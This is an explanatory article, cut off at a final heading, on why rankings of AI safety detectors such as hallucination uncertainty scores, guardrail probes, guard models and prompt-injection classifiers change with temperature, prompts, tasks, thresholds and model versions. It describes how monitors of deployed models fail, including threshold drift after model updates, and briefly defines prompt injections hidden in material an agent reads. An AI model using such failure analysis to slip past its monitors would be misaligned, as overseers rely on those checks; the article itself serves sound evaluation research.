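# Why rankings of AI safety detectors change with decoding settings, prompts and model versions

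## How detectors are compared, and what counts as a change of ranking

A detector is any method that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for a safety-relevant property, such as whether an answer is false, a prompt asks for help with a crime, or a web page contains hidden instructions for the model reading it. A detector that runs on a deployed model is called a monitor. Several detectors usually exist for the same property, so researchers rank them on the same test cases, and developers pick a monitor from near the top. The ranking can depend on the test conditions. A detector that ranks first when a model answers with little randomness may rank lower when the same model answers with more, and changing the prompt, test set or model version can have the same effect.

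### Kinds of detector

An uncertainty score estimates how unsure a language model is of its answer, and developers use it to flag likely errors. The simplest scores use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer. Others compare several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if five samples all name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and high if they name three different cities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores and sorts them by the access they need. Some require the model's token probabilities or internal states, while others need only its text and so also work on a model that a developer can reach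 only through another company's interface.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted such probes on 3,200 prompts labeled harmful or benign. Their probe averages one layer's activations over the prompt and computes the score as a weighted sum of those averages.

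Guard models, by contrast, are separate language models or classifiers that label the text of prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned for the task, would label a request for bomb-making instructions unsafe. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with a question in its prompt, so it needs no such training. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave a judge the user's request and text from a tool, and asked whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first token of the reply.

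Liu mainly studied a cheaper way to do the same job, using a small text classifier to screen each item before an AI agent sees it. The classifier checks for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as the description of a calendar event. Similar classifiers score essays and articles for signs that they came from a language model. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for this second kind, tests them on human writing and on text that language models generated or rewrote.

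Each extra monitor uses computing time and adds false alarms, so a developer usually deploys one for a given purpose and has to choose it beforehand, from a test run or published scores. According to Liu, teams pick injection detectors by their results on public benchmarks. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, describe the same decision for a model that runs on a phone or laptop. The engineer needs one method for withholding doubtful answers, and has about 16 GB of memory and no time to generate twenty extra answers per question.

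### From scores to error rates

Suppose a detector scores ten prompts, four harmful and six harmless, on a scale where higher means more suspicious. The developer sets a threshold of 6 and flags every prompt that reaches it. The last two columns show the same prompts after a change adds 3 to every score.

| True label | Score | Flagged at 6 | Score plus 3 | Flagged at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | 9 | yes | 12 | yes |
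| harmful | 8 | yes | 11 | yes |
| harmless | 7 | yes | 10 | yes |
| harmful | 6 | yes | 9 | yes |
| harmless | 5 | no | 8 | yes |
| harmful | 4 | no | 7 | yes |
| harmless | 3 | no | 6 | yes |
| harmless | 2 | no | 5 | no |
| harmless | 1 | no | 4 | no |
| harmless | 0 | no | 3 | no |

The most common summary of such a list is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case (here a harmful prompt) scores above a random negative one, with half credit for a tie. Four harmful and six harmless prompts make 24 pairs. The harmful prompts scoring 9 and 8 are each above all six harmless ones, the one scoring 6 is above five, and the one scoring 4 is above four. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

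AUROC does not depend on how common harmful cases are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows this with simulated scores. Repeating each negative case 99 times left AUROC at 0.866 but reduced average precision from 0.884 to 0.354, because average precision falls when a larger share of alarms are false.

A monitor, though, has to act on each case, so it needs a threshold. The threshold determines its operating point, which consists of the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) and the true-positive rate (the share of harmful cases it catches). At a threshold of 6, the toy detector flags one of six harmless prompts (17%) and catches three of four harmful ones (75%).

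A detector with a false-positive rate of 17% would be useless in most deployments. Liu points out that a detector screening everything an agent reads processes far more harmless text than injected text. On 100,000 harmless items a day, a 17% rate produces 17,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at 1%. Many evaluations therefore report detection at 1% false positives, which is the share of positive cases caught when the threshold flags 1% of harmless ones. The toy example has only six harmless prompts, so even one false alarm exceeds 1%. Avoiding any false alarms requires a threshold above 7, which lowers detection to two of the four positive cases, or 50%.

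Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch different numbers of harmful prompts before their first false alarm. A rival detector might rank one harmful prompt first, a harmless one second, the other three harmful prompts next and the remaining harmless ones last. It would also rank the harmful prompt higher in 21 of 24 pairs, but it would catch only one of the four harmful prompts before its first false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a much wider gap between AUROC and detection in practice. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms.

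Thresholds for low false-positive rates also need many harmless examples. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless cases as the test, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in deployment, where developers must set the threshold beforehand.

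### Moving every score by the same amount

Adding 3 to every score changes none of the 24 comparisons, so the AUROC stays at 0.875. Detection at 1% false positives also stays at 50%, provided the developer chooses a new threshold. At the old threshold of 6, however, the detector now flags three of the six harmless prompts and all four harmful ones. Subtracting 3 instead makes it flag none of the harmless prompts and only one of the harmful ones.

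*proxymate* (2026) proves the general rule that any transformation that strictly preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on that order. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measured the consequence on constructed data. A constant shift changed AUROC by 0.0000, while accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37% of the loss when Varshney weakened the signal itself.

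The rule holds only if the same transformation applies to every case. If a detector gives all coding questions higher scores than all history questions, pooling the two subjects mixes scores on different scales, and harmless coding questions can score above harmful history ones. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports pairs of detectors in which one outperforms the other on every task separately but does worse on some mixture of the tasks. Aligning the scores within each task removed all of these reversals.

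### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Researchers who have ranked the same detectors twice often compare the two lists with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of detectors and check whether both lists put the same one ahead. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Five detectors make ten pairs. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, E on one test and C, A, B, E, D on another. C moves above A and B, and E moves above D, so the two tests disagree on three pairs and agree on seven. Kendall's tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

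If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs, d, can be calculated from tau. Since tau = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, d = (1 − tau)/2. In the example, tau is 0.4, so d is 0.3, or three pairs in ten. A tau of 0.89 means that about 5% of pairs reversed. Liu found a tau of 0.01 between two prompt-injection benchmarks, which means that about half did.

Tau gives every pair the same weight. It falls as much when D and E swap places as when C overtakes A, although only the second change affects which detector a developer would deploy. Tau can therefore be high even when the top detector has changed, and low when only the detectors below it have changed order.

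### Three different events

A report that a detector "does not transfer" can refer to any of three events, which call for different responses. For example, detector A might have an AUROC of 0.90 and detector B an AUROC of 0.85.

In a general drop, a new test is harder for both detectors, so A falls to 0.75 and B to 0.70. The developer should expect more errors, but A is still the better choice. Mittal and Mittal found an extreme case caused by faulty labels. Four detectors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 on one question set scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on another, where an automatic labeller had marked many wrong answers as correct.

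In a ranking flip, detector A beats detector B under one set of conditions and loses to B under another. If A's score falls to 0.75 and B's only to 0.80, a developer who chose A on the first test has the worse monitor under the new conditions. Both scores can also fall without the order changing, so you can't tell from a drop in the average whether the ranking held.

The remaining event is a threshold failure. A and B keep their AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85, and A is still the better detector, but its fixed threshold no longer gives the error rates the developer intended. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated release. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives. A new threshold may be enough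 to fix this failure, so switching detectors is the wrong remedy.

### Telling a flip from chance

Small differences between detectors can come from chance in which cases the test contained. Mittal and Mittal ranked four hallucination detectors on two small language models. The tau between the two rankings was −0.667, which means that five of the six pairs of detectors reversed. These reversals are not strong evidence of instability, because the models answered so few questions correctly that each AUROC rested on only 5 to 12 correct answers. On one model, the top two detectors scored 0.892 and 0.887. Mittal and Mittal could not separate the winner from the runners-up on either model because the confidence intervals overlapped so much.

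The usual check is the paired bootstrap. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then scores both detectors on this draw and records the difference between their AUROCs. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the lead is probably not due to the choice of test cases. Both detectors are scored on the same draw because the same cases tend to be hard for both, and this shared difficulty largely cancels in the difference. Separate intervals for each detector don't account for it, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark whose smallest test set has 33 examples, warns against reading its own separate intervals as formal pairwise tests. *Pinocchio* (2026) also uses DeLong's test, which directly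 compares two AUROCs measured on the same examples. Convincing evidence of a flip requires an interval for the difference that is above zero under one set of conditions and below zero under the other.

Even a clear interval covers only part of the uncertainty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) keeps its fitted probes fixed through 2,000 draws, so its intervals leave out the variation from retraining them. Retraining from different random starting values gave AUROCs with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014, enough to reorder detectors with similar scores.

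### What a configuration contains

A configuration is everything that researchers hold fixed in one evaluation. Its main parts are:

- the monitored model and its version, including any compression of its weights;
- the prompt, including the system prompt and the template that wraps the user's words;
- the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token. The best known is the sampling temperature: near zero the model almost always takes the likeliest token, and higher values make unlikely ones more common;
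- the dataset;
- the labelling rule that decides which cases count as positive;
- the threshold rule, for example "flag 1% of harmless validation prompts".

A configuration grid is a set of configurations over which researchers repeat the same comparison. Smaller choices can also affect the comparison. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) split its data into five parts and computed AUROC in two ways. On long-text questions, one detector ranked first with 0.731 when AUROC was averaged over the parts, but fell to 0.688, behind another detector's 0.728, when all the predictions were pooled before the calculation. Another choice is whether to count false alarms per reading or per task. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per reading will stop 40% of harmless tasks if it takes ten independent readings per task.

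Detectors have their own settings, such as the layer a probe reads, the question a judge receives, or the length at which a classifier cuts off its input. Changing one of these in effect creates a different detector, even if its name stays the same. One of Liu's classifiers, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the source of the text. Tagging tool outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on harmless outputs from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another.

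When an uncertainty score relies on repeated sampling, the monitored model's settings are easy to confuse with the detector's, because the monitored model also generates the detector's extra samples. The temperature of the answer shown to the user is a setting of the monitored model, while the number and temperature of the extra samples are settings of the detector. Mittal and Mittal, for example, drew five extra answers per question, where the original work on semantic entropy used ten. Raising a single temperature for both purposes changes the answers under test and the detector at the same time.

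## Forty-six uncertainty scores on four hallucination tasks

A hallucination is a statement that a language model produces without support from either the documents supplied with the question or what it could have learned in training. Uncertainty scores can catch hallucinations only if the model is less confident in what it invents. Agnimo and colleagues tested this by running their 46 scores on four tasks and three open models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Each of the 12 combinations of task and model, which they call panels, has its own ranking of the scores. One score that needs a lot of compute ran on only two tasks, so 45 have complete results.

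### What each task counts as an error

In RAGTruth, the model receives a text or a table and has to summarize it, answer a question from it or describe it in prose. Human annotators marked every passage of the answer that contradicts the source or goes beyond it. An answer with any marked passage counts as an error, even if the passage is true. By this rule, 57 to 67% of the answers were errors, depending on the model.

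PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models answer without a source text. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judges each answer against a reference. The three models got 86 to 93% of the questions wrong, excluding those they declined to answer.

LongWiki questions require long answers. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and the judge checks every claim against Wikipedia. The quality score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of claims that are supported, and the number of supported claims divided by 32 (capped at 1). An answer that scores below 0.5 counts as an error. A short answer can therefore count as an error even if all its claims are correct. For example, an answer with ten correct claims gets 1 on the first number and 0.31 on the second, for a quality score of 0.476.

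NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that do not exist. A model makes an error when it accepts the false premise. Models did so in 83 to 96% of cases, and Llama-2-7B rejected only 72 of 2,000 premises.

### How the scores work

Sequence probability is the simplest score. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

U = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T).

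Summing the negative log probabilities of an answer's tokens makes longer answers look more uncertain. If every token has probability 0.9, a 2-token answer scores 0.21 and a 20-token answer scores 2.11. Perplexity, in the version used here, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so both answers score 0.105.

A token may have a low probability only because the model had several synonyms to choose from. Claim-conditioned probability is meant to discount such cases. At each position it takes the ten most likely tokens, and a second model labels each alternative as agreeing with the top token, contradicting it or neither. The method divides the total probability of the agreeing tokens by the combined probability of the agreeing and contradicting tokens, then multiplies these ratios over the whole answer. If the agreeing tokens have a total probability of 0.7 and the contradicting ones 0.2,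 the ratio at that position is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

Semantic entropy belongs to the family that samples extra answers, ten per question in this study. With P(C) as the share of probability in meaning group C, it equals

−Σ P(C) log P(C).

Two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.50. Eccentricity needs only the text of the sampled answers. It places them in a graph according to how strongly they contradict each other and measures how widely they scatter. CocoaMSP is a hybrid that multiplies sequence probability by the average dissimilarity of the samples.

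AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. It takes the weight each token puts on itself in the middle layer and sums the negative logarithms of these weights over the question and the answer. Because it is a sum, it also tends to grow with length.

Self-assessment scores are based on the model's own evaluation of its answer. To compute P(True), researchers give the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of "True".

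Density methods measure how unusual an answer looks from the inside. Let e be the model's activations averaged over the answer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of such averages over a training set. The Mahalanobis distance is

√((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)),

and a large distance counts as high uncertainty.

### Changing the task and changing the model

Agnimo and colleagues ranked the scores by AUROC in each panel and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. The last column gives the share of reversed pairs that corresponds to each tau.

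| What changes | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with the model fixed | 0.09 to 0.13 | 43.5 to 45.5% |
| Model, on LongWiki | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| Model, on PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 17% |
| Model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 33% |
| Model, on NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 35% |

Changing the task reverses almost as many pairs as a random reordering would, so a ranking from one task says little about the order on another, even for the same model. The AUROCs behind these figures, averaged over the three models, show how individual scores rise and fall:

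| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Eccentricity (contradiction) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
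| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Eccentricity scores 0.15 higher than AttentionScore on PreciseWikiQA but 0.29 lower on RAGTruth. A developer who picked Eccentricity for short factual questions and then used it to check summaries would have a monitor that does worse than chance. Claim-conditioned probability leads on only one task, but it is the safest choice of the eight because it never falls below 0.61 in this table.

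The tasks differ in more than the kind of hallucination. Answers run from a few words to a few hundred, humans labelled one task while a language model labelled the other three, and the share of errors ranges from 57 to 96%. The low tau shows that the ranking of the scores does not carry over from one task to another, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Changing the model alters the rankings less on average, but the effect on RAGTruth is large. On Mistral-7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability lead with AUROCs of 0.76 each. Answer length, which is just a token count, is behind them at 0.70. On Llama-2-13B, answer length comes first with 0.75, followed by AttentionScore with 0.69, while sequence probability drops to 0.63 and claim-conditioned probability to 0.58. The standard deviation of each AUROC is about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.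 P(True) rises from 0.48 on Mistral-7B to 0.63 on Llama-2-13B.

The bottom of the ranking is steadier than the top. Mahalanobis distance and a close variant were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 panels, while AttentionScore made the top three in three panels but had an average rank of about 22. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density methods fail because a hallucinated answer is still a typical output for the model, so its activations need not look unusual. On RAGTruth, the distance is smaller for errors, and reversing its sign would give an average AUROC of 0.73, higher than any score in the table. Reversing the sign would not help everywhere, because on NonExistentRefusal the distance's AUROC is 0.18 for Llama-2-7B but 0.60 for Llama-2-13B.

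### Answer length as a confounder

Under RAGTruth's rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one bad passage, so longer answers are more likely to count, if only because they have more passages. On Llama-2-13B, the error rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Any score that increases with length will therefore predict hallucinations to some extent, whether or not it measures the model's uncertainty.

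Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities and differ only in that perplexity divides by length. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.63 and perplexity 0.35. On NonExistentRefusal the figures are 0.76 and 0.25, and the token count alone reaches 0.87. In these two panels, sequence probability is probably detecting mostly length.

To check this, Agnimo and colleagues split the RAGTruth answers into five groups of similar length and recomputed AUROC within each. Token count's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 on average, as expected when length hardly varies. On Mistral-7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group, so on that model they detect something besides length. On both Llama models, their AUROCs fell to around chance or below. AttentionScore's AUROC rose from 0.50 among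 Llama-2-13B's shortest answers to 0.77 among its longest. Length therefore accounts for part of the change in order between models, and a single AUROC over answers of all lengths does not show this.

The same check was impossible on LongWiki, where more than 99% of Llama-2-13B's answers reached the 256-token limit. That limit also explains why token count scores 0.49 there. Raising it could make length a useful signal again and change the ranking without any change to the detectors.

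### Changing the judge or the definition of an error

Three of the four tasks rely on a language model for their labels, so a different judge might produce a different ranking. Agnimo and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B and kept the same answers and uncertainty scores. Across the nine panels, the rankings under the two judges had Spearman correlations (another measure of rank agreement, with 1 for identical orders) of 0.91 to 0.995. This is the most stable result in the study, and it held even for Mistral-7B on LongWiki, where the two judges agreed on only 72% of the labels. The agreement does not show whether either judge was right, since both could make the same mistakes.

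RAGTruth separates answers that contradict the source from answers that add unsupported information. Ranking the scores by how well they detect whether an answer contains an error gave similar orders for the two types with Mistral-7B (a correlation of 0.93) and Llama-2-13B (0.85), and less similar orders with Llama-2-7B (0.61). The researchers also ranked the scores by how well they reflect how much of an answer is wrong, measuring how much average quality improves when the most uncertain answers are removed. On this measure, the correlation between the two types was negative for all three models, as low as −0.56 for Mistral-7B, and none of the five best scores for one type was among the five best for the other.

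Even changing the cutoff for what counts as an error can reverse the ranking of two scores. For Llama-2-13B on LongWiki, sequence probability slightly outperforms semantic entropy at the standard cutoff of 0.5 (0.589 against 0.577). At a cutoff of 0.7, semantic entropy leads by 0.678 to 0.566. However, only 26 answers pass the stricter cutoff, so this reversal may be due to chance.

### Evidence from other models and datasets

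The three models in this study date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The study had to use them because RAGTruth's human annotations belong to fixed answers from particular models, and recovering the token probabilities required running those answers back through the same models. The results don't show how the 46 scores would rank on a current frontier model. Studies of other models also find that the ranking depends on the dataset.

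Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, collected answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. On Gemini's answers, the probability of the least likely token was an excellent score for NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ranking was partly stable, with scores that check whether sampled answers entail or contradict each other staying near the top and language-model judges staying near the bottom. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.88 and the best judge had 0.51.

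All six datasets ask questions with short, definite answers. Agnimo and colleagues also found that contradiction-based scores did well on such questions, but the same scores fell below chance on RAGTruth. The stable part of Bouchard and Chauhan's ranking may therefore hold only for question answering.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of 37 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, with five decoding methods and four datasets. Most of its detectors compare an answer with a source text or a reference answer, which uncertainty scores don't need. The detectors' ranking still changed with the dataset. On one dialogue dataset, Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, agreed with human labels better than GPT-4 did, with weighted F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.83 and 0.77. On a question-answering dataset,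 GPT-4 led by 0.66 to 0.53. GPT-4 had the best average of all the detectors, whereas the judges in Bouchard and Chauhan's study did badly. The two results don't conflict, because those judges were weaker models working on other tasks.

The study's subtitle calls hallucination detection a "mirage", and one finding illustrates why. On two dialogue sets, two detectors labelled every answer a hallucination. Because more than 80% of the answers were hallucinations, both detectors were right on the same large share of answers, but this agreement is not evidence that either method works.

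For answers from the 37 models and five decoding methods, Kulkarni and colleagues compared how much hallucination each detector reported, without human labels to show which detector was right. Greedy decoding and beam search, which favor the likeliest text, generally produced fewer apparent hallucinations than random sampling. The decoding method therefore affected the level of the scores, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would change the detectors' ranking.

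### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the model matters so much to a score based on disagreement. The researchers drew three answers per question from four models and divided the hallucinations into two groups. In the first, most of the samples give the same wrong answer. For example, a model called LLaDA answered "baseball" three times when asked for the sport of the footballer Masahito Noto. In the second group, the wrong answers vary.

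Disagreement between samples separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROCs were 0.34 to 0.55, roughly chance. Some of this gap is built in, since agreement between answers both defines the groups and supplies the score. When Darshan and colleagues instead used word overlap or similarity of meaning between whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

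The share of repeated errors depends heavily on the model. It was 65 to 77% for LLaDA and 16 to 30% for Dream, a model of similar size. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, 57% fell into a different group for each model. When asked for the title of Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

Because AUROC is an average over the positive cases, the overall figure follows from the mix. With r as the share of repeated errors,

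overall AUROC = r × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − r) × AUROC(varying).

For LLaDA on the question set TriviaQA, this is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or 0.61. For Dream it is 0.303 × 0.511 + 0.697 × 0.881, or 0.77. The same detector scores much higher on Dream, although it is no better at catching varying errors there. A detector that does not depend on disagreement would gain less from the change of model, so the two detectors' ranking could reverse. This last point is an inference from the numbers reported by Darshan and colleagues, who did not rank detectors against each other.

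### When the prompt changes which answers are wrong

Changing the prompt can similarly change which questions a model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several forms, shuffling the answer options, shuffling the worked examples that precede the question, or paraphrasing the text. They call it prompt multiplicity when accuracy stays about the same but the answers to individual questions change.

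On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-chat answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and reordering the options changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the model changed its answer on 61% of the questions in at least one ordering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy and changed its answer on 31%. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, most errors persisted whatever the form of the prompt.

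This can reverse the ranking of two detectors even when accuracy stays constant. For example, a model might answer ten questions under prompts A and B, getting the same four right and the same two wrong both times. The other four are unstable: it gets questions 1 and 2 wrong under A, and questions 3 and 4 wrong under B. Accuracy is 60% under both prompts. Both detectors correctly give the unstable questions higher uncertainty scores than the six stable ones, which all get the same low score. Detector X scores questions 1 and 2 highest, and detector Y scores questions 3 and 4 highest. If the scores stay the same, X has an AUROC of 0.67 under prompt A and 0.50 under prompt B, and Y has the reverse. In practice, the detectors would rescore the new answers, which could shrink or enlarge the reversal.

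The example assumes detectors that respond more to instability than to error, and Ganesh and colleagues have some evidence that common ones do. For each model, they averaged each of four detection scores, including perplexity and entropy, separately over correct and incorrect answers, and then over stable and unstable ones. Across the 16 models, the difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of score and dataset, while the difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in only 6. On TruthfulQA, where errors are mostly stable, none of the four scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

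The paper's conclusion that such techniques detect consistency and "not correctness" is stronger than its results support, because half of the tests for correctness succeeded. The tests also compare averages, so they don't measure how well a score would sort individual answers. The study shows that the set of errors changes with the prompt, but all the scores came from each benchmark's default prompt, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of detectors changes too.

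## Sampling temperature and hallucination detectors

Several newer studies label each answer as correct or incorrect, which Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of decoding methods did not, so they can compare AUROCs. They vary one decoding setting, the sampling temperature. At moderate temperatures most rankings hold, though some detectors with similar AUROCs swap places. At very low or very high temperatures, detectors that rely on disagreement between sampled answers perform worse relative to a detector that prompts the model to check its answer.

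### What temperature does to repeated answers

At each step a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score, zᵢ. The sampler turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's original probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 increase the lead of the likeliest tokens, and temperatures above 1 reduce it.

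Suppose each question has two possible answers, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on question A, and 0.6 and 0.4 on question B. Its likelier answer is right on questions like A and wrong on questions like B. A simple detector draws five samples and flags the question unless all five agree. If the likelier answer has probability p, the chance that all five agree is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. Because the detector either flags a question or doesn't, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the chances of agreement on A and B.

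| Temperature | Five samples agree on A | Five samples agree on B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

At temperatures near zero, the samples never disagree, so the detector cannot separate A from B. At a temperature of 2, they disagree on most questions of both kinds, which is almost as uninformative. The original probabilities of the main answers, 0.9 and 0.6, separate A from B perfectly at every temperature. A third detector with a constant AUROC of 0.70 would outperform the disagreement detector at temperatures of 0.1 and 2 but do worse from 0.25 to 1.

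High temperatures distort a model's output more with a real vocabulary than in the two-answer example. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and another 1,000 tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, a temperature of 2 cuts the most likely token's probability to 0.09. The model then produces different text almost every time, even when the correct answer is by far its most likely output at temperature 1.

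Many samplers also remove unlikely tokens, which makes the output less random at a given temperature. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches p, and drops the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the sampler would drop the second answer to A and keep both answers to B. The five samples would then always agree on A, and the detector's AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.96. Two studies with a temperature of 1 may therefore be testing quite different amounts of randomness.

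### Scores read from one answer

Temperature has less effect on scores that use the token probabilities of a single answer. If the model always picks the most likely token for that answer and the software returns the original probabilities, the temperature of any extra samples does not affect the score.

Temperature does matter if the sampler also draws the answer being tested. At a temperature of 1, the model gives its second most likely answer to question A one time in ten. When it does, the answer's negative log probability is 2.30 instead of 0.11, and its label may also change.

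Some software can also return probabilities after the temperature adjustment, which can reorder scores even when the text stays the same. For example, at a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.5 and one alternative at 0.5 looks more certain than a token with probability 0.4 and 60 alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token still has a probability of 0.5, but the second rises above 0.999.

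### A small reversal between two sampling scores

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, studied how fine-tuning affects hallucination detection and repeated one test at three temperatures. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and about 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, drawing ten samples per question. SelfCheckGPT, one of the four scores in this test, counts how many samples support the main answer. Degree of Uncertainty measures how weakly the samples connect to one another in meaning. Predictive entropy averages the negative log probabilities of the samples. The AUROCs before fine-tuning were:

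| Score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of Uncertainty | 0.8500 | 0.8661 | 0.8703 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.8419 | 0.8620 | 0.8737 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.8155 | 0.8259 | 0.8205 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.7793 | 0.7815 | 0.7819 |

Degree of Uncertainty leads SelfCheckGPT by 0.0081 at a temperature of 0.6 and trails it by 0.0034 at 1.0. Gaps this small may be noise. Hu and colleagues also ran the test at 1.0 with three random seeds, and Degree of Uncertainty averaged 0.8625 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.8585. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.005 and 0.010, both larger than the difference between the averages.

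The same reversal appears in all three fine-tuned versions of the model. At a temperature of 1.0, SelfCheckGPT leads by 0.010 to 0.012, and it also leads in the averages over three seeds. At 0.6, Degree of Uncertainty leads by at most 0.0035, which is close to a tie. The four models aren't four independent tests, because they answered the same questions and three of them are modified copies of the first. The evidence suggests that SelfCheckGPT benefits more from a higher temperature, but it doesn't establish that the ranking reverses.

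In the same study, changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model had larger effects than changing the temperature. Two of the scores, sequence probability and mean token entropy, are computed from a single answer. Mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty about each next token. On the original model, it led sequence probability by 0.846 to 0.815. Adding ten examples of short answers to the prompt put sequence probability ahead by 0.800 to 0.780, and fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method, put it ahead by 0.866 to 0.830. These figures come from single runs, but the gaps are several times as large as those in the temperature test.

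### Self-verification at extreme temperatures

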